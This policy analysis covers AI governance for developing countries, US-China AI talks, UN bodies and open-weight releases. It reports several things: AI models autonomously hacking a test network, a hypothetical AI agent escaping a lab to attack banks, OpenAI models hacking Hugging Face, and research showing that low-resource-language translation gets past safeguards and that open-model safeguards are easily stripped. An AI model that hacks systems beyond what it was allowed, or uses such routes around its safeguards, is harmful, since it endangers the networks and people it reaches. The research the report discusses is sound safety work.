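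The barrier argument works well against rules that small developers would have to follow, but much less well against tests that apply only to the most capable models, since almost no developing country is about to build one. For most of them, the more realistic danger is losing access to other countries' models because of stricter rules.

### Harms that poorer countries can't defend against

Poor countries may need safety rules more than rich ones because they have less protection when something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues think AI adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low adoption limits some risks, such as bad advice from chatbots, but not AI-assisted hacking.

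The latest evidence on AI hacking is worrying. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had its security reviewed and left no deliberate way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

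The institute turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. So the test doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a well-defended bank. But the lack of defenders in the test is less reassuring for a hospital that also has nobody defending its network.

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the pace of progress surprised the institute. Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). This is good advice for organisations that can afford to follow it.

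The best Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, have been about three to eight months behind the best American ones overall. If the gap in hacking were the same, anyone could download a model with similar hacking abilities between March and August 2027. It could take longer, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking than in other skills.

Better AI will also help defenders, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Even if defenders gain more overall, those slowest to fix their software could be worse off. A large American bank can use the newest model to find its own weaknesses and pay engineers to fix them within days, while a small mobile-money company in Tanzania may depend on a foreign supplier for its software and wait weeks for the fix.

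### Safety in Hausa and Swahili

Many AI models are less safe in languages that are rare in their training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of the problem. In one of them, from 2023, translating harmful requests into such languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for widely used languages. Bengio and colleagues note that many current models resist most attacks of this kind, so the exact figures are out of date.

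More recent work suggests that the underlying weakness remains. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal signal associated with refusal as models processed harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, the signal was less than 10% as strong as in English. The models represented literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the requests almost identically. They seem to capture the meaning of the requests but fail to connect it with the safety training they received in English.

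A weak internal signal doesn't measure how often users get dangerous answers, but other evidence is closer to everyday use. *LSR* (2026), which presents a safety test for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training with human feedback reduced harmful answers by about 45% in well-resourced languages but only 20% in others. If a model gave harmful answers to 10% of risky questions before this training, the rate would fall to 5.5% in English and 8% in a language like Hausa.

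AI can hurt ordinary users who aren't trying to misuse it. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Testers who translate an English list of questions would probably miss this, because the list wouldn't mention products sold in northern Nigeria. Mixing languages also weakens safeguards, and millions of people in African cities normally talk this way.

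This is partly a problem for rich countries too. An attacker in London can translate a request into Zulu, so a model's weakest language can give anyone a way around its safeguards.

Development-first policies can accidentally make the problem worse. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a finding that training a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even if the new training data is harmless. A ministry that adapts an open model to Amharic should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.

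Fixing these safety gaps looks affordable. One team built a safety filter from just 1,000 examples that outperformed larger systems. Another trained a filter on nine South-East Asian languages and reported a 48% improvement over a standard filter designed mainly for English. African languages have fewer safety tests than other regions' languages, so developers in Africa would first have to find out what needs fixing.

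### Excitement and nervousness

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI products and more likely to expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. These attitudes fit the governments' positions quite well, since the early safety summits were largely a Western project and India later changed the emphasis.

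The survey is weak evidence about the poorest people, though. Ipsos does most of its interviews online, and in many developing countries the people it reaches are richer, more urban and better educated than average. The 2025 edition included only one sub-Saharan African country, South Africa. The averages also count each country equally, whatever its population.

People can be excited about AI and still support safety rules. Ipsos notes that many people feel both excited and nervous. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, including some in sub-Saharan Africa, found more people mainly concerned than mainly excited. More respondents trusted their own country or the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

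### Conflict over releasing weights

The approaches conflict most over open-weight models because nobody can undo a release. Bengio and colleagues explain that removing a model from hosting sites can deter casual misusers, but determined ones will find another copy. The developer also can't force users to install a fix.

Filters that run outside an open-weight model can't stop someone who controls the computer, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls them trivial to disable. Retraining a model to remove its built-in safeguards takes very little computing power, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

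Open weights disproportionately benefit people with less money, who can adapt a model to a minority language, keep patient records on their own machines and avoid the cost of building a model from scratch. Open weights also help safety researchers. The team that studied Twi and Hausa needed to see inside the models, which outsiders usually can't do with closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access may therefore undermine safety.

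A simple calculation shows when a delay for testing is worthwhile. Suppose a model's users would gain *b* dollars a month, and testing would delay its release by *t* months. Let *p* be the probability that the model enables a disaster costing *H* dollars, and *q* the probability that testing would prevent the disaster. Waiting makes sense if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *t* × *b*.

If users would gain $20 million a month from a new model, delaying its release by three months for testing costs them $60 million. If the model has a one in 100 chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, and testing would halve that chance, the delay saves an expected $100 million. If the chance is one in 10,000, the delay saves only $1 million, and the lab should release the model without waiting.

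These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure *p* with much confidence. But the calculation suggests that governments should reserve long delays for models with dangerous capabilities and leave a small translation model alone. It also leaves out fairness, because a clinic in Malawi might be harmed by a delay that mostly protects people elsewhere.

Testers often try to estimate "marginal risk", meaning how much danger a release adds to what people can already do with other models. This is reasonable for one release, but small increases add up. If every new model were 5% more dangerous than the last, the danger would double after 15 releases, and each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added very little.

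Kimi K3 shows how difficult it is to decide whether to release a model's weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the British and American tests, TechInformed reports, and Moonshot then released the weights. The Decoder quotes a warning that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". K3's release was probably acceptable because the model is weak at hacking, but releasing a model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did will be harder to defend.

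*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety, and warns that the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove that open models are safe. One way to do this would be a staged release, in which a lab gives the weights first to auditors and then to larger groups. Developing countries would care a great deal about who belonged to those groups, and would accept a delay much more easily if universities in Nairobi and Dhaka got the weights at the same time as ones in Boston.

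### Licensing costs

A licence that costs every developer the same hurts small ones most. If the required tests and paperwork cost $1 million, they would add 0.1% to a $1 billion project but 50% to a $2 million project in Nairobi.

Regulators can avoid much of this by exempting weaker models. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and models in that category carry extra duties. Adapting an existing model to Swahili would take a tiny fraction of that computation. But training compute is only a rough guide to danger, and a model trained with little of it could still be good at hacking.

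Exemptions don't help if the original developer needs the licence and responds by keeping its model closed or out of small markets. A safety-first government that wants support from poorer countries could pay for the tests itself, as governments often do for research on neglected diseases.

### Common ground

The three approaches agree more about what to test and report than about what to forbid.

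Testing AI in local languages is the clearest example of a measure that serves all three priorities. It protects people from bad advice, makes AI useful to more of them, and helps companies sell their products. Going by Nolan's description, the promise companies made in New Delhi doesn't set a minimum number of languages or require them to publish the results. Buyers could impose these requirements themselves. For example, a ministry could refuse to pay for a medical chatbot until the supplier published its error rates in each language patients use.

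Incident reporting should also appeal to all sides, since a report that a chatbot answering in Hausa recommended a poisonous product could help both Niger and Nigeria. Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have little information about how companies test and monitor their models, and that some governments have begun to collect data on serious incidents more systematically. Companies may resist because reports can embarrass them or reveal secrets. Aviation regulators address a similar problem by keeping some reports confidential and protecting the people who make them. An AI reporting form also has to be usable by someone like a nurse who has never heard of the company behind the model.

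Evaluation skills may be the most useful of the three, because a country without them has to rely on others' claims about a model's safety. CTC Sentinel objects that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results. The Trusted AI Commons could give governments free tools for checking such claims, but governments would still need people who know how to use the tools. A small country could start with a few testers who speak its languages and know its hospitals. It doesn't need its own version of Zero Energy and could get the results of more dangerous tests from a foreign institute it trusts.

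## Who should make the rules: two powers, a coalition or all states

A Nigerian ministry can insist on a safety test in Hausa without asking any other government. Limits on the most dangerous models need wider agreement, because a single lab that ignores them could harm people everywhere. There are three main ways to reach that agreement. The United States and China could settle the most important rules between themselves and invite others to join later, a coalition of willing countries could start without waiting for either power, or all 193 UN members could negotiate the rules.

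| Test | The US and China | A coalition | All UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover those who can build dangerous systems? | Almost all of them today | Only if both powers join | Yes, if both powers accept the rules |
| Do the governed consent? | No, for about four-fifths of humanity | Only in member countries | Most governments do, though not always their citizens |
| Can anyone enforce the rules? | Each power can control its own companies, but not the other power | Partly, through market access and supplies for making chips | Only the Security Council, where both powers have a veto |
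| How fast can it act? | Months, when both leaders want a deal | Months for a declaration, years for a treaty | Years |

No design passes all four tests, so the best choice depends on the rule. A limit on training the most powerful models would achieve little unless both powers joined. Next year, a dozen countries could agree on a form for reporting AI accidents and let others adopt it.

### The case for starting with the two powers

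An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the organisations that could build a dangerous system, because the two countries have most of the compute and the leading developers. Both governments can also make their companies obey, as the US order to Anthropic and China's approval rules for chatbots show.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an encouraging but limited precedent for a deal between leading powers. After years of failed talks on a wider ban, American, Soviet and British negotiators took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other countries signed within months, but France and China refused, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year. A US-China deal on AI could spread just as quickly, but it could have the same weakness if a lab in France or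 the United Arab Emirates caught up and its government refused to join.

Talks can be useful even if they don't lead to an agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but also a reason for China to say as little as possible.

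### US-China talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from the two countries have also met unofficially. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an American who has spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security discusses AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks as concerns both countries share.

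The official dialogue resumed only after Trump and Xi agreed to it in Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, treated the promise of the new channels as uncertain. They have since produced an agreement. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, that each country notify the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Six days later, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for this and a regular dialogue on AI.

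The US and China use different names for their dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference would matter if one side later argued that the dialogue covered only the most advanced systems.

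An alert channel could prevent a war. If an AI agent escaped from an American lab and started breaking into banks in Shanghai, a call from Washington within the hour would make Beijing less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar deal in 1971 to warn each other about accidents with nuclear weapons, and they signed their first treaty limiting missiles eight months later.

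But a channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI channel's rules are also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It also isn't clear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a case like the one in summer 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

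Bessent expected the next round of talks to go further. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump was less keen. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote two days later that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

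Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but much looser. An officer who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in a minute would still count as involved, and "major" excludes most of what armed drones do.

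The main dispute between the two countries, over chip export controls, is outside the AI talks. The September proposal did not cover these controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The new American chip rule took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think it will test the improvement in relations. Experts cited in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite mutual mistrust and American accusations of AI theft.

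Leaving chips out probably made the channel possible, since neither side had to give up anything valuable, but it also limits what the talks can achieve. Washington and Beijing have not agreed to limit, test or inspect any model. A deal to slow AI development would require China to accept being behind or the United States to accept a smaller lead, and chips would be central to either concession. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

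### What a two-power deal would mean for everyone else

China tells developing countries that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI. But in Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both positions make sense for Beijing, which wants votes in the General Assembly and also needs to deal with the only country ahead of it in AI.

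A deal between the US and China could affect people who had no part in it. If the two agreed to keep private the weights of any model with strong hacking capabilities, a clinic in Malawi might not get the next free model. The clinic's government would have no chance to ask for an exemption or for cheap access to a closed model instead. Roytburg reports that when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September, Pakistan argued that countries should not use safety as a reason to keep technology from others.

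The alert channel has the same gap. If an American model attacked a hospital in Nairobi, the deal would not require Washington to warn Kenya. The two governments could fix this without giving anything up, by passing alerts to any country whose networks are at risk.

Still, Kenya might prefer a deal it had no say in to no deal at all. If a US-China agreement halved the chance of a global disaster, it would halve that danger for Kenyans too. Other countries' consent matters most where their interests diverge from those of the two powers, as they do over open models and the price of access, and less for a promise not to let AI launch missiles.

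### A treaty among middle powers

Other governments could also try to act without waiting. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to work together and said Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". (Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies.)

The most ambitious version of this idea is a treaty banning the development of superintelligence. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, who also described the dominance doctrine, propose that middle powers begin by banning it at home and letting each other verify compliance. Members would then restrict trade with countries that refused to join. Each new member would make staying out more expensive, until even the United States and China preferred to sign.

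Middle powers have some leverage over chips. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, South Korea makes most of the fast memory, and Japan supplies essential materials. If they stopped selling, American and Chinese companies would soon struggle to build new data centres.

However, the companies could go on training models with the chips they already have, so an embargo would only slow the growth of compute. The United States could also retaliate quickly. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego, and South Korea and the Netherlands both depend on American military protection. It's hard to imagine either country imposing an embargo unless a disaster had already frightened its voters.

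A weaker treaty looks more realistic. Members could agree on the tests a powerful model has to pass, share the cost of running them, and keep untested models out of their markets. American companies would have a reason to comply because they want to sell in Europe, Japan and Canada. But the treaty wouldn't stop a lab from building a dangerous model and using it only internally, or from releasing its weights to people who ignore the ban.

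"Middle powers" usually means countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, and sometimes India and Brazil, but not poorer countries such as Togo. A coalition of rich democracies could easily write its tests without anyone in West Africa seeing them, so it would do better on consent only if poorer countries could join early and vote. They would also need something in return, such as free use of the members' laboratories.

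### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI on 30 November 2026. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and plans to put AI at the top of the agenda. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
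- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's immediate worry is that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards for discussion before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

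The G20 is an unusual coalition because it includes both the United States and China, along with Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. On paper, it combines the coverage of a two-power deal with much wider consent, as its members have about two-thirds of the world's people. But the G20 cannot enforce its decisions, and because it works by consensus, Washington, which rejects global governance of AI, could remove any sentence it disliked. The host can also influence who attends. In November 2025, Trump said that South Africa would not be invited to the Miami summit.

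The first and fourth guardrails are too vague to break. Independent checks are more specific and the most promising place to start, because Bessent has already said he wants to exchange testing methods with China. If the two powers are willing to compare how they test models, they might let British or Indian experts take part.

The Compact offers little to governments that put development first. None of its guardrails mentions computing, finance or local languages. The offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise could greatly help countries that have no testers of their own. Britain would make the proposal more attractive by committing to test models in their languages.

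An agreement at the end of Britain's presidency could also come too late if self-improving AI is as close as Burnham fears. A group of countries that adopted the institute's standards early in 2027 would be acting several months sooner, even if the United States refused to join.

### How the UN process works

At the UN, any member can propose a General Assembly resolution. Members negotiate the text and then adopt it by consensus or vote on it, with one vote per country. On subjects like AI, the result is a recommendation. The UN's work on AI has gone through six steps:

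1. **March 2024:** The General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265, which the United States led, by consensus. It called for trustworthy AI that supports development.
2. **July 2024:** It adopted Resolution 78/311, which China led, also by consensus. This one focused on helping developing countries build AI capacity.
3. **September 2024:** In the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue.
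4. **August 2025:** Resolution 79/325 set out how both would work.
5. **February 2026:** The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members.
6. **July 2026:** Governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue.

The UN took 22 months to get from an agreement in principle to a first meeting, while Britain held the Bletchley summit less than five months after announcing it. Much of the UN's delay came from negotiating details that a smaller group could have skipped, but those negotiations also give Fiji the same formal say as France. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its demands for capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

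The panel's members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish a yearly report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) records that diplomats and experts who met in New York in February repeatedly said the panel should explain the evidence without prescribing policy. Nearly half of its members come from developing regions, which is less than those regions' share of the world's population but far more than their share of AI research.

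One of the panel's first findings was that the United States and China hold 90% of leading compute. This was unsurprising, but the figure is useful because it comes from a body that neither country controls. A Kenyan negotiator can now cite it without relying on an American think tank or a Chinese ministry.

### The vote of 117 to 2

The General Assembly would normally have appointed the AI panel without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The appointment passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

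The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

The panel can't regulate anything, since its only power is to publish reports. The UN Charter also requires the organisation to promote solutions to international economic, social and health problems. AI affects all of these, as well as the security and human rights that the American delegate wanted the UN to focus on. The United States had itself led the first UN resolution on AI two years earlier. Even in August 2025, the Trump administration let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus, though it forced a vote on another text at the same meeting.

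A stronger version of the American objection is that scientific advice can lead to global rules. The UN's climate panel can't bind anyone either, but its reports helped lead to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. A government that wants no global rules on AI might reasonably oppose the scientific body that could make the case for them. But this is an argument against the rules, and it doesn't show that the UN lacks the right to study AI.

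The United States was almost alone in the vote. Britain, which spoke after the vote, asked only that the panel publish its working methods. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined the European Union in welcoming the panel. Ukraine abstained over one expert whom Russia had nominated, but otherwise supported the panel.

But the 117 votes are weaker evidence of support for global rules. Governments were approving a list of 40 names, which placed no obligations on them, and another 72 members didn't vote. A country could support the panel and still oppose any treaty. If the vote had also covered a limit on training runs, China might well have voted differently. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries, but didn't say what these should require.

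### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE counts delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, and over 3,000 participants in all. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) cites lower figures from the co-chairs, of 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

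The Dialogue drew 163 delegations, far more than any other forum on AI. But attendance is a weak measure of influence, because most of the agenda is set beforehand. The United Nations Foundation reports that just over 40 countries took part in the first consultations. A small embassy in Geneva may have one diplomat covering AI, trade and health, so the countries with the most staff tend to shape the text before the rest arrive.

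Campaigners and researchers who met right after the Dialogue had similar complaints. The Global Network Initiative reports that they wanted to know how the organisers chose the agenda, and wanted the communities AI affects to have more than "symbolic participation". They also asked for specific commitments before the New York meeting, including "red lines" that AI must not cross.

The Dialogue could do more by working on technical standards. Participants in the United Nations Foundation's meeting called standards a "hidden power" because they reach engineers, which political declarations rarely do. If the New York meeting agreed on a definition of a serious AI incident, standards bodies and buyers could adopt it without waiting for a treaty.

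### The only UN body that can bind everyone

The Security Council can impose obligations on all 193 UN members. In 2004 it ordered every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. If the United States and China agreed, it could do something similar for AI, for example by requiring all countries to punish the theft of model weights. That would be fast and legally binding, but 15 governments, five of them with a permanent veto, would be writing laws for the world. India and Pakistan both complained about this in 2004.

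When the Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments for shared rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's compliance and, after that, a global alert system.

The first step should be easy because a 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, but the second is much harder. The treaty still has no inspection system. The United States rejected a draft of one in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets, and AI companies guard theirs at least as closely.

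In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) thinks the private ownership of AI is the greatest obstacle to all of these designs. In the Global Digital Compact, governments committed to follow human rights law but only "called on" technology companies to respect it. The companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. Chesterman accepts that governments still have real power over them, as export controls show, but doubts that those with power have much reason to use it towards a common end. He also argues that major new international institutions have usually needed a crisis, as with the nuclear inspection agency, which was created after Hiroshima.

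### The nuclear bargain

A deal that lets a few countries keep the most powerful AI while others accept limits would look a lot like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India refused to sign. The treaty let only members that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members had to let inspectors check their nuclear material.

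The treaty offered help with nuclear energy. It also committed its members to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, which made the unequal deal tolerable because the inequality was supposed to be temporary.

India objected that the treaty put strict duties on countries without the bomb and hardly any on those with it. China had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war, and the treaty would have made China's nuclear advantage over India permanent. India wanted the nuclear powers to limit their own arsenals as part of the same deal. Its foreign minister later described the system as "nuclear apartheid". Like India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003.

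The complaint about disarmament has proved largely justified. The number of warheads has fallen sharply since the 1980s, but more than 12,000 remain. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons completely, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. India, meanwhile, benefited from refusing. In 2008, the main exporters of nuclear technology gave it an exemption that let it buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons.

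Yet the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved much of its purpose. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. Many countries accepted an unequal deal because it also stopped their neighbours from building a bomb, and that benefit didn't depend on the five recognised nuclear powers keeping their promises.

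An AI version would lack several things that made the nuclear treaty work:

- **Something to inspect.** Enriched uranium is rare and hard to make. Inspectors could count advanced chips in a similar way, but anyone can copy a trained model in minutes.
- **A line between peaceful and dangerous uses.** A power station can run on uranium that is useless for a bomb. A model that repairs software can often attack it too, so "peaceful AI" is a harder thing to promise.
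- **A stable threshold.** A bomb from 1967 is still a bomb. Suppose the calculations needed to reach a given ability fall by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train now would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the level where the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.
- **Government ownership.** States built the bombs, while companies build frontier models and could move or sell them.

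Developing countries also gain less from their neighbours' restraint. Few of them are about to train a frontier model, so Ghana gains little from Senegal's promise not to. They would want a deal to restrain the two leading powers, but restraint by the leading powers was the part of the nuclear bargain that failed.

A fairer deal would put the same limit on everyone. Natorski uses a standard definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate according to principles that apply to a whole class of actions. A rule that no one may release a model with certain hacking capabilities before independent testing would meet this definition, though it would affect only a few companies for now. The deal should also give poorer countries computing time and access to tested models on the day they sign, so that they don't have to trust a promise about the distant future.

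### Votes on military AI

Military AI gives some idea of how the three designs work when powerful countries have a lot to lose. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, under a UN weapons convention. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty, and progress has been very slow.

Supporters of new rules therefore took the question to the General Assembly. In December 2023, it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but this time the United States was one of five countries that voted against, along with Russia.

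Most developing countries have supported stricter rules. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in 2023, and West African governments did the same a year later. India is the important exception. It builds its own weapons and has armed rivals on two borders, so its position is closer to the great powers' than to Costa Rica's. Chesterman observes that the more able countries are to deploy autonomous weapons, the less willing they have tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments.

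The coalition approach hasn't done better. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its declaration. The undemanding text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, careful testing, and some sharing of information about national oversight. The United States and China both declined to sign, although both had endorsed an earlier version at The Hague in 2023 and the United States had endorsed another in Seoul in 2024.

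Nine months later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi privately agreed on a similar principle. They seem to find it easier to promise restraint to each other than to a meeting of 85 governments, perhaps partly because a private understanding gives other countries no text to hold them to. Because the understanding is private, an officer in Pakistan or the Philippines also has nobody to ask whether the promise covers a particular drone.

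The 35 governments that signed in A Coruña, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, can at least apply the principles to the weapons they buy. Ukraine's signature is notable because the country uses AI-guided drones in a war for its survival.

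## How states outside the two powers act in practice

A government can sign a declaration with little consequence, so signatures and votes are weak evidence of where it stands. Its purchases are better evidence, because once a ministry has moved its records into one company's data centre and trained its staff on that company's software, it will find the decision hard to reverse.

### Four ways to stay out of a camp

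Governments that call themselves non-aligned do at least four different things.

A **neutral** government treats both powers alike and takes no part in their disputes. Neutrality is hard to keep up in AI because American chips come with conditions. Under the November 2026 rule on Chinese customers, for example, a data centre's owner helps enforce one side's rules against the other.

A government that **hedges** spreads its suppliers and agreements so that nobody can dictate terms, and puts off choices it can't undo.

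**Selective alignment** means picking a side one subject at a time, such as American chips, Chinese phone networks and European-style privacy law.

**Self-reliance** means replacing foreign suppliers with domestic ones. No country has done this for the whole AI stack, but some have done it for one layer, such as models in their own languages.

A state that buys from both Chinese and American suppliers isn't necessarily hedging. A ministry might use a Huawei data centre because China offered the loan, and Google's email because everyone already knew how to use it, and have no plan for losing either supplier.

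### Five countries

| Country | Chips and clouds | Models | Agreements | Main gain | Hard to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | American chips, mostly American clouds | American chatbots, some Indian models | Pax Silica | Data-centre investment | American terms for chips |
| Brazil | American chips, American and Chinese clouds | American chatbots, Portuguese models adapted from open ones | WAICO | A planned TikTok data centre | American licence conditions |
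| Kenya | A Huawei-built national data centre, American clouds | American and Chinese | A partnership with India and Italy | Startup capital and infrastructure | Huawei's mobile-money system |
| Malaysia | American chips, American and Chinese clouds | American and Chinese, some Malaysian | WAICO | A data-centre boom | American demands to police chips |
| United Arab Emirates | American chips and clouds, Chinese telecoms equipment | American, plus its own | Pax Silica | Large numbers of advanced chips | American limits on Chinese partners |

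#### India

At the New Delhi summit, India presented itself as what an Indian academic, quoted in Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way*, called a "third-way alternative". Its technology ties, however, lean towards the United States. India banned TikTok in 2020 and left Huawei out of its 5G trials the next year, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised to invest tens of billions of dollars there. India joined Pax Silica during the summit and isn't among the known founders of WAICO. Ratna argues in *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy* that Washington used the week of the summit to put together its whole approach to developing countries.

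Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* describes India as central to the American export strategy "despite its non-aligned mantra". It also finds that India, helped by a 20-year tax holiday for data centres, is building AI compute faster than it can use it. Much of the domestic capacity sits idle even at subsidised prices. The government plans to add 20,000 GPUs to the 38,000 in its national programme, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Compute as Statecraft* (2026), but a shortage of chips doesn't seem to be holding Indian users back.

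Under a deal between India and the United Arab Emirates, the Emirati state-owned technology group G42 will install a supercomputer in India, using Emirati money and chips from the American company Cerebras. Joshi (2026) explains in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that the data must stay in India under Indian rules, and Shaping Tomorrow reports that an Indian government computing centre will run the machine. India gets the computer without paying for it and has a say in how people use it. Ghosh (2026), in *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*, presents the deal as a challenge to American companies. It may challenge American cloud companies, but India will still need replacement chips from an American chipmaker.

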